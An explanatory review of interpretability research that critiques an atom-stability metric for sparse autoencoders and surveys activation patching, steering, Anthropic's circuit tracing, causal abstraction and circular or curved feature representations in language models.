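- Stability is the largest share q for which μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1). Here K_q is the number of active units that a share q of inputs don't exceed, and μ_q is the overlap that a share q of pairs don't exceed.

Perfect atoms would score 1 on both. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in training runs with other random seeds, but a dictionary could score 1 on stability as defined here even if no other run reproduced it.

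Using percentiles also gives up the theorem's guarantee, which depends on the worst pair. In one of the group's dictionaries, with 221,184 latents, the most overlapping 0.2 percent of pairs is 49 million pairs, all of which could be near duplicates.

The definition is too permissive when there are exactly as many directions as dimensions. For any invertible square D, the atomic inner product makes every overlap zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. So 2,304 directions picked at random would count as ideal atoms of Gemma 2 2B, with K = 2,304. The definition can't exclude them because it deliberately leaves K unspecified. Good scores are informative only if K is also small, and even then they need support from other evidence.

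### Whether the overlaps are on the right scale

When there are more atoms than dimensions, the atomic inner product also violates the theorem's assumption that each direction has length 1. The squared length dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹d averages n/m, which is about 0.01 in a dictionary with 96 times as many latents as dimensions. Two identical atoms with that squared length would overlap by only 0.01, so they would pass the test for any K up to 48.

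Dividing each overlap by the two atoms' lengths fixes this. The 2026 paper's formula for stability omits the division, and its proofs assume that atoms have length 1. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, includes the division when calculating overlaps between atoms.

The published scores suggest that the group also divided by the lengths in 2026. For a TopK SAE with K = 50, stability is the share of pairs that overlap by less than 1/99. Without the division, over 99.9 percent of pairs in the Gemma 2 2B dictionary would fall below that threshold, but the reported stability is 39.3 percent.

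For comparison with that figure, random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score about 37 percent. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 dimensions, they would score about 45 percent, and the TopK SAE there scored 49.3 percent. So a TopK SAE's score depends mostly on K and the number of dimensions, and very little on what the SAE has learned.

### Why neurons score close to zero

In the 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues averaged the scores over the layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons had a fidelity of 100 percent and a stability of 0.5 percent. Latents from Gemma Scope and its Llama counterpart, Llama Scope, had a fidelity of 48.8 percent and a stability of 68.2 percent. The 2026 paper reports the same pattern.

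According to the Methods section of the 2026 paper, the group scored the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream (its column in W₂). Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons in each MLP block but only 2,304 dimensions for their output, so these vectors have to overlap, which makes their stability imperfect. The paper introduces neurons differently, as the coordinates of the activation space. Coordinate axes are at right angles, so scoring them should have given perfect stability. The fidelity of the vectors is perfect because the block's output consists entirely of them.

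Stability is low mostly because the definition counts a unit as active whenever its strength isn't exactly zero, and Gemma and Llama use smooth nonlinear functions that almost never return exactly zero. K, the number of active units, is therefore about 9,216 on every input, so overlaps must be below 1/18,431, or about 0.00005, to meet the condition. Only about 0.2 percent of random pairs do. A layer of perfectly monosemantic neurons would also score close to zero unless most of them had a strength of exactly zero.

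The low stability is hardly evidence of widespread polysemanticity, though Hu and colleagues regard the two as consistent. A fairer test would ignore activations too small to affect the output and measure how much fidelity is lost. If MLP neurons are as sparse as Arora and colleagues report, their measured stability could rise considerably.

### Sparse autoencoders on the same scale

To find better atoms, the group trained SAEs with a new activation rule, BiJumpReLU. Each latent has a positive and a negative threshold, and the SAE sets its strength to zero only if it lies between them. One latent can therefore be active in two opposite directions, like a neuron with two poles. These are the average scores on Wikipedia text for six layers of Gemma 2 2B:

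| Dictionary | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Gemma Scope, about 65,000 latents | 75.5% | 67.4% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| TopK, K = 20 | 79.6% | 84.9% |
| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% |

BiJumpReLU had the best average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and the models included two image generators. Its stability was always above 98 percent, and its fidelity ranged from 85.5 percent for Stable Diffusion to 97.3 percent here.

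Hu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to use thresholds. When K atoms are active, interference can give an inactive atom a reading of up to εK times the largest strength. A threshold can separate the active atoms from the inactive ones if

weakest strength > ε(2K − 1) × largest strength

With ten active atoms and overlaps of at most 0.02, the weakest atom must be more than 38 percent as strong as the strongest, which is a demanding condition for real activations. The proof shows that an SAE with the right directions can identify the active atoms, but not that training will find those directions. It also doesn't fully establish the exact reconstruction that the theorem claims, because overlapping atoms distort each other's readings. For example, two atoms of strength 1 that overlap by 0.02 both come out as 1.02.

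The comparison with Gemma Scope isn't like for like. Google trained Gemma Scope on a large general collection of text, while Hu and colleagues trained their own SAEs on activations from the datasets they used for the scores. They also gave their SAEs over three times as many latents as the larger Gemma Scope dictionary in the table. In 2025 they acknowledged that the public SAEs may not suit the test data, and wrote that they included them to show how unreliable reconstruction from such features is, not to claim that their own SAEs were better. Comparisons among their own SAEs are fairer because these share the same data and dictionary size. But all the ones with a sparsity penalty used the same λ, which may suit some activation rules better than others.

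### More atoms than data

The size of the dictionaries relative to the data is a more serious concern. The SAE for each layer of Gemma 2 2B in the table had 221,184 latents and was trained on 300,000 activations. In a later experiment with 123,000 dictionary entries, the group used about 147,000 atoms.

A dictionary with at least as many atoms as there are activations can store each activation as its own atom. Every description then uses one atom, the reconstruction is perfect, and for K = 1 the coherence condition allows any overlap below 1. Such a lookup table would therefore score 100 percent on both fidelity and stability without revealing any structure in the model.

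Many atoms in the trained SAEs respond to several inputs, so the SAEs were not pure lookup tables. The 2025 paper lists the atoms active for "Beijing" in early layers of Gemma 2 2B. One responds to eight Chinese cities, including Shanghai, Wuhan and Hong Kong, which looks like a real category. Another responds only to Beijing, and a third responds to Beijing and Cadbury.

Hu and colleagues describe no separate test set of activations that the SAE had never seen, which would show how much it had memorised. In their 2025 experiments, the dictionary had to grow with the amount of data to keep fidelity high. They interpret this as more data containing more atoms, which could be true, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. If a layer has a fixed stock of basic units, the number needed should eventually level off, just as the number of known chemical elements did not keep rising with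 every new mineral.

### Atoms and human meanings

The definition doesn't involve meaning, so the researchers tested for meaning separately. For each SAE and layer, they sampled ten units and up to ten inputs that activate each one. A unit's monosemanticity is the share of those inputs in the largest subset with a common, reasonably specific meaning. A language model judged the text examples and people checked its answers, while people alone judged the images.

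Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE type, stability and monosemanticity had a rank correlation of 0.71. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. The association is fairly consistent, but sparsity could explain much of it. Fewer active units per input automatically raise stability, and probably also narrow the range of inputs that activate each unit. Rare units also have an advantage, because a unit that only one input activates gets a perfect score. Comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active units would show whether low overlap contributes anything by itself.

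The group then tested whether atoms match human concepts, using HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts label entries (words and phrases) with basic units of meaning called sememes. It kept the 2,135 sememes that apply to at least two entries. For each sememe, it searched every layer for the atom whose activating entries best matched the labelled ones. It measured the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of entries activating the atom that have the label) with recall (the share of labelled entries that activate the atom).

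Only about 1 percent of sememes were recovered by a single atom. In Gemma 2 2B, the best single atom had an average F1 of 0.31. Combining atoms, 62 on average, raised this to 0.81. For "Malawi", two atoms covered all eight labelled entries and one other, "Kwacha", the country's currency. For "morning", 40 atoms covered all 113 labelled entries and 20 others, including "get up early", "bagel" and "cryptanalysis".

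Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. The low single-atom scores show that atoms and sememes seldom correspond one to one, but the high scores for combinations are less convincing. The search could choose up to 800 atoms from all layers, adding whichever one improved F1 most, and any atom with at least half of its entries inside the target set was eligible. Suppose every entry activates some atom that responds to just one other entry. The search could then cover a random set of entries with a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

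The group checked whether F1 depended on how many layers a combination spanned and found almost no correlation. This doesn't rule out that the search could also score well on random sets. Running the same search on invented sememes, with the same sizes but randomly assigned entries, would show how much of the 0.81 reflects meaning.

### Representation without computation

The definition also leaves out how the network uses its atoms. Fidelity and stability depend only on a layer's activations and the dictionary that describes them. Replacing all the later layers would therefore leave the atoms and their scores unchanged, even if the new layers didn't use half of them. Listing the atoms of two neighbouring layers also doesn't explain how the weights between them turn one set into the other.

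Hu and colleagues suggest that their results could explain why attempts to edit a model's knowledge often fail or have side effects. If a concept is spread over dozens of atoms, changing one direction will alter only part of it and may disturb other concepts that share the same atoms. The prediction is reasonable, but they ran no interventions to test it.

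## Whether changing a unit changes what the model does

To find out which of a layer's units the later layers use, researchers change a unit's value partway through a run, let the rest of the network carry on, and measure

effect = output with the unit changed − output with the unit left alone

They mostly do this by removing the unit, copying in its value from another run, or pushing it up or down.

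### Removing, copying and pushing

Anyone who ablates a unit has to choose a value to replace its activation. If a neuron's activation stays close to 4 on ordinary text, replacing it with zero gives later layers an unusual input. Using the neuron's average activation, or its activation on some unrelated text, avoids this problem. Even then, the rest of the network may compensate for the change, making the unit look less important than it is.

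Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a carefully chosen second prompt. To test whether a group of neurons carries information about which country the prompt names, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The capital of Peru is" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Chile is" and note the probabilities of "Lima" and "Santiago".
3. Run the Chile prompt again, but overwrite the chosen neurons at the token "is" with their saved values from the Peru run.
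4. Compare the new probabilities with those from the two ordinary runs.

The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Run | Lima | Santiago | ln(Lima/Santiago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru prompt | 0.80 | 0.01 | 4.38 |
| Chile prompt | 0.02 | 0.76 | −3.64 |
| Chile prompt with the neurons' Peru values | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |

The patch raised the probability of "Lima" by 0.08 out of a possible 0.78, so by that measure the neurons carry about 10 percent of the difference between the prompts. On the logarithmic scale in the last column, the patch covered 2.95 of the 8.02 difference, or 37 percent. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how close the model came to answering "Lima", and the second measures how far the balance shifted between the two cities. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhang and Nanda showing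 that real patching results also depend on the measure and on how the researcher alters the prompt.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so the patch can't reveal neurons that represent "capital". Finding those would require a contrasting prompt such as "The currency of Peru is". The direction of copying matters too. If the model needs two groups of neurons to produce "Lima", copying only one group's values from the Peru run into the Chile run may not change the answer, while copying the same group's values from the Chile run into the Peru run would stop the model from producing "Lima".

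Steering adds a chosen direction d to the residual stream, with a strength α that the researcher sets:

h ← h + αd

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) points out that if d is the vector an MLP neuron writes to the stream, steering along d is the same as raising the neuron's activation by a fixed amount at every token. Its example is a neuron in a small Qwen model whose vector has a length of 0.606, so moving the stream by 10 units means raising the activation by 16.5. Steering results are harder to interpret than patching results because the model may never produce the steered value itself, whereas it produced the patched value on some real prompt.

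### Tracing a whole calculation

Changing one unit at a time shows little about how units work together. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing many of the steps behind a single output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

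The method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of latents, few of which are active at once, but it learns to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of reconstructing activations. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents.

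Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which made the test harder than ordinary text would.

To study a particular prompt, they add the transcoder's error back into the replacement model at each layer and token, and hold the attention weights and layer normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly. These corrections would produce a match even with a useless transcoder, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is good.

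With these quantities fixed, the direct influence of one latent on another is a simple product:

edge = strength of the source latent × weight between the two latents

If a "Texas" latent has a strength of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" latent is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. The edges arriving at a latent add up to its input before the activation threshold. Together, the edges form an attribution graph, and even a short prompt can produce millions of them. A pruning program typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. People then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

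One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" latents activating "Texas" latents, which combined with "capital" latents to promote "Austin", as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" latents in the original model, the "Texas" latents weakened, but the latents for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is better evidence than the suppression, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from saying "Austin", but few would make it say "Sacramento".

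### A rhyme before its line

In the best-known case, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the researchers set out to show that the model does not plan ahead, and expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

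The graph instead showed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a latent for "green", it wrote one ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The "rabbit" latents also contributed to the model's choice of the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

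Lindsey and colleagues tested whether pushing a "green" latent would make the word "green" likelier wherever they applied it. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and pushed "green" at each token in turn. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break, which makes it much more plausible that the model uses the information there to prepare the ending. They also pushed the "rabbit" or "green" latent in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70 percent of cases.

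The 70 percent figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted. We know less about how often the model plans on its own. The group found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the relevant latents.

Interventions also supported an explanation of why the model invents some answers. According to Anthropic's summary, the model declines questions by default, and latents for familiar names switch this default off. When the researchers activated "known answer" latents on a question about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model fairly consistently answered that he plays chess.

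### How much the checks on a graph prove

Each graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by changing latents in that model. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results, so they could not adjust a label to fit an outcome.

But their procedure guarantees some of the agreement. It holds the activations before a chosen layer at values that follow from the change, so direct effects in those layers must match the graph. Only effects in later layers and on the output can contradict it. The group acknowledges this and gives most weight to effects on the output.

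The changes were often larger than anything in a normal run. In one experiment, the group wanted the model to give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite. It suppressed the "antonym" latents and activated the "synonym" latents at six times their strength in an ordinary request for a synonym. The change began to work at about four times that strength. If those latents were the whole mechanism, their ordinary strength should have been enough, so something else in the model was presumably still pushing the output towards the opposite.

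Because the method fixes the attention weights, its graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. Lindsey and colleagues found this gap in one of their examples, where a crucial step from "opposite" to "large" seemed to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to.

The transcoder may also reach the model's output by a simpler route than the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose workings were already known. The transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the network's behaviour but incorrectly described how the network produced it.

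The sparsity penalty helps to explain why. Suppose the model works out "Texas" in one layer and "Austin" in the next. An accurate transcoder needs two active latents. But since a latent can write to later layers, a single "Dallas" latent could write both "Texas" and "Austin". In Ameisen and colleagues' formula, the penalty for a latent is proportional to the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of its strength times the length of everything it writes. With strengths, lengths and the scaling constant all set to 1, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 for the two latents and tanh(√2) = 0.89 for the combined latent. The transcoder with the lower penalty would show a shortcut where the model takes two steps. Evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary. For the Dallas prompt, the "Sacramento" result is reassuring, because a model that used only the shortcut should have kept answering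 "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes. According to Anthropic's summary, understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. If failures take as long as successes, each satisfying account of a short prompt takes about four times that effort on average.

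The method can use MLP neurons as its units instead of transcoder features, as Ameisen and colleagues note, and Arora and colleagues have since traced circuits this way. They tested one neuron whose description was the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. In most of the examples, varying the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Changes this moderate give better evidence of the neuron's ordinary role than raising its activation to many times its normal value would.

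### When a push goes astray

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat Anthropic's earlier steering results with public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these attempts worked well. A latent in layer 18 activated on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and increasing its activation changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

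A latent in layer 29 had the automatic label "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". It apparently responds to the token "coff", which begins both words. When Ronge and colleagues strongly reduced its activation and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". The intervention changed the model's word choice and showed that the label was inaccurate. Testing the latent only on questions about drinks would not have revealed the error.

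Other pushes had stranger results:

| Label of the latent | Unsteered answer | Steering coefficient | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | Baseball | 1 | Soccer |
| Tennis and related terms | Baseball | 2 | Tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | Margarita | 5 | Coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | Margarita | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Hummingbird | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

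Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering is fragile and that the right strength varies with the latent and the layer. They chose their examples to warn against hasty generalisation and don't claim they are representative, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of latents behave unexpectedly when steered.

The soccer result is weaker evidence than the coffin result. The study shows only one continuation at each strength, sampled with a fixed random seed, so a slight change in the probabilities can produce a different sport even if the push made "tennis" more likely. Reporting the probability of "tennis" at each strength would show whether it did. The robin result is harder to dismiss because it stayed the same at three strengths.

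### From an effect to a normal job

The largest steering experiment so far covered every MLP neuron in one language model. An online library from October 2026 records how the model answered "Who are you?" when each of the 442,368 neurons was pushed alone, once up and once down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

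A strong push on a neuron can move the residual stream to a state it never normally reaches, and the later layers will still turn that state into some answer. Since the question was always about identity, it isn't surprising that many of the odd answers were odd identities. These answers therefore don't show that the model has tens of thousands of neurons whose job is to store a character.

To connect a neuron with a character, an experimenter would need to push random directions by the same amount and see how often those pushes also produce characters. Repeating each push with other questions would also help, as would checking whether the neuron is active when the model plays that character without a push.

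Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, report that many published recipes for steering with one neuron have turned out to be fragile or nonspecific. In their own experiment, they compared a small Qwen model's activations on guarded and eager replies and picked out one neuron in layer 9. Raising its activation made a chatbot character more distant. Three language models rated this effect as stronger than that of changing randomly selected neurons, and a blind comparison by people supported this. The control makes it unlikely that just any neuron would produce the effect, but this neuron could still have a broader function that also affects tone.

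Hu, Jiang and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. For example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden failure came from the disturbance to other regions, so it was poor evidence of what the silenced region itself does. They recommend that researchers state what operation a part performs, then predict which quantities should change and which should stay the same.

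Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on the sum 36 + 59. Their graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. When they reversed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The tens digit stayed at 9 both times, which supports the claim that there are two paths, but the second answer doesn't fit the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

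One of the same last-digit latents, which responds to adding a 6 and a 9, was unexpectedly also active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number. Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a latent for adding 9 and 9, and the predicted year became 1998. An accidental side effect of the replacement is unlikely to have produced a year ending in 8, the last digit of 9 plus 9.

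*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of claim, using a model's refusals as its example. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal under the conditions of the test. Neither result shows that the layer contains the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak. The third kind of claim, about which change would have made the model refuse one particular request, needs even stronger evidence.

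### One network, several explanations

More than one explanation may fit the results of even a complete set of interventions. Researchers often describe the explanation they want in terms of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always produce the same answer.

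A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1:

n₁ = ReLU(a + b)

n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = n₁ − 2n₂

An output above 0.5 counts as yes.

| Inputs | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network counts. The first neuron, n₁, holds the number of ones in the input, the second, n₂, is 1 if both inputs are 1, and the network answers yes if n₁ is more than twice n₂. Another explanation is that the network combines logical conditions. Let O = n₁ − n₂, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and let A = n₂, which is 1 if both are. The network answers yes if O is 1 and A is 0.

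Both explanations correctly predict the result of every intervention. An experimenter can set O and A to any combination of 0 and 1 by setting n₁ to O + A and n₂ to A, and the network will always give the answer that the logical explanation predicts. Changing the neurons directly confirms the counting explanation just as well. But the units in the counting explanation are the neurons, while one of the units in the logical explanation is a direction that mixes both neurons.

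Interventions still exclude some explanations. The network can't be computing "a without b" and "b without a" separately, because its neurons have the same values in both cases. Joshi and colleagues describe the general situation, in which the evidence narrows the possibilities to a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. They compare it to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

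If the mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables can be any function, far too many algorithms pass the test. Suppose a network answers correctly and produces different activations for every input, as large networks usually do. For an algorithm that also answers correctly, someone can write a lookup table that assigns to each activation vector the values the algorithm's variables have on that input. For each altered combination of values, the table names another activation vector that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. Activations are continuous, so there are many vectors to choose from. The algorithm then passes every test, whatever the network actually does between input and output.

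One reply is to restrict the mapping, for example by requiring each variable to be a direction in activation space. This rules out the lookup table but doesn't always leave a single explanation. In the two-neuron network, both the count and O are directions, so both explanations remain. Allowing only single neurons would leave just the counting explanation, but it would assume that neurons are the right units.

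Another reply is to require that an explanation also work on inputs that nobody used to construct it, which a lookup table can't do because it has no entries for them. This requirement also distinguishes the two explanations of the small network. If both inputs are 0.5, then n₁ is 1, n₂ is 0, and the network answers yes. The counting explanation predicts yes because the total is 1, but the logical one predicts no because neither input is 1. Redefining O as the total capped at 1 would make the logical explanation fit again, but it would then be the counting explanation in different coordinates.

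Testing on new inputs isn't enough unless the mapping is also limited. If the activations still contain a copy of the inputs, a sufficiently powerful mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from that copy, and it will get them right on every new input even if the network never calculates them. The two replies therefore work best together, with a mapping too simple to do the calculation and test inputs that differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

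Joshi and colleagues also discuss methods with proofs of what they can recover. One, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the properties that vary, but not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, it can't separate them, and the researcher needs pairs in which sentiment changes while the topic stays the same.

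## Curves, regions and weights as alternative units

Neurons and SAE latents each give an analyst one number per token, but some properties don't fit into one number. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0°. Adding four days means turning by 4 × 51.4° ≈ 205.7°, which leads from Monday to Friday. Every position on the circle has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle:

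| Day | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A neuron that reads only the cosine is equally active on Thursday and Friday. Tilting its direction by 10° gives all seven days different values, but from highest to lowest they run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, so "one day later" is sometimes a step up and sometimes a step down. With both coordinates, adding days is the same operation from any starting day:

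cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The right-hand side contains the sine of the starting angle, which a unit that holds only the cosine can't supply.

### One feature or two

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition for deciding whether the weekday circle is more than two ordinary features, a cosine and a sine. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude could vary independently, and a token that names one breed of dog doesn't name another, so both examples are reducible. The circle isn't reducible, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't remove that dependence.

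The circle also has no natural starting point. Placing Monday at 90° instead would change both coordinates of every day but not the plane that contains the circle, so the plane is a better candidate for a unique unit than either axis. The unstable SAE latents that Gerasimov and colleagues reported may also be arbitrary axes of a stable space.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2 they found rings for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups for irreducibility. They found few other features they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them. They also say that scoring degrees of reducibility may be somewhat subjective.

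They then tested whether models use the rings, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29, while guessing would get about seven right. They moved the activation at the weekday's token to another day's place on the ring and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. For this task, the two coordinates that locate a day on the ring therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that later layers used.

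GPT-2 also has the rings, but it answered only eight of the 49 questions correctly, so having the rings doesn't show that a model can calculate with them. In May 2026, Goodfire reported an addition module inside Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation a little towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. That suggests a continuous ring on which every point stands for a time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and found that the ring behaves more like seven separate states.

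Researchers pushed the activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the ring of weekdays in equal steps at layer 2. The later layers responded strongly to steps between weekdays but hardly at all to steps near one. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, although neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When the model had to predict a train's departure hour, pushing along the ring made almost no difference, while pushing in a direction off the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In 32,799 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

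Pushing at layer 28 did produce smooth changes, as earlier experiments had. Gupta and colleagues expect late layers to represent the coming output, and probability can shift gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" even if the model doesn't represent a day in between. The steps at layer 2 might occur because weekdays are separate words, but when the group removed all weekday words from the possible outputs, the pattern weakened without disappearing.

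None of this undermines the arithmetic result, which needs only the seven positions. But it is a reason not to fit a smooth curve through a few averages and treat every point on it as meaningful. Infinitely many curves pass through the same seven points, so unless real activations fall between those points, the curve's shape there comes from the analyst's choice.

### Counting along a curve

Character counts take many more values than weekdays do. The Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens with no direct information about line length, so it has to count characters. Gurnee and colleagues report that it represents the counts along curved manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces) that occupy only a few dimensions. The model adds up token lengths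 to get a position on such a curve, and attention heads "twist" the curves before the model makes a prediction. Individual latents each cover part of the curve, much as a place cell in an animal's brain responds to one part of a room.

Bending a line of counts can leave more space between neighbours. If 100 counts lie on a straight line of length 2, neighbours are about 0.02 apart. On a circle of diameter 2, which is no wider, they are about 0.06 apart, so a later layer can distinguish 41 characters from 42 more easily. A curve that bends through further dimensions can spread them out more. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks.

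An SAE has to describe such a curve with straight directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, worked out how it can do so. They treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds:

h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ maps it into activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the ordinary picture of features as directions. For a curve, the SAE could use the same small set of latents everywhere and vary their strengths to represent different positions, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It could instead give each stretch of the curve its own latent, which they call shattering. Dilution is between the two, with many overlapping latents, none of which belongs to a compact set.

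The SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution, needing many more latents to rebuild a curve than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others represented the decade. Goodfire's plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of temperature, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of the range and a latent for extreme heat covers the other. Both labels are accurate, but an analyst couldn't learn from either one that the model has a temperature scale.

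Bhalla and colleagues tried to group latents that belong to the same manifold by recording which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Their statistical model, which physicists developed for magnets, cleanly separated latents for colours, days and temperatures. Comparing the latents' directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate them, though the test covered only three concepts with three latents each. The statistical model also revealed a manifold nobody had been looking for, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call their method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

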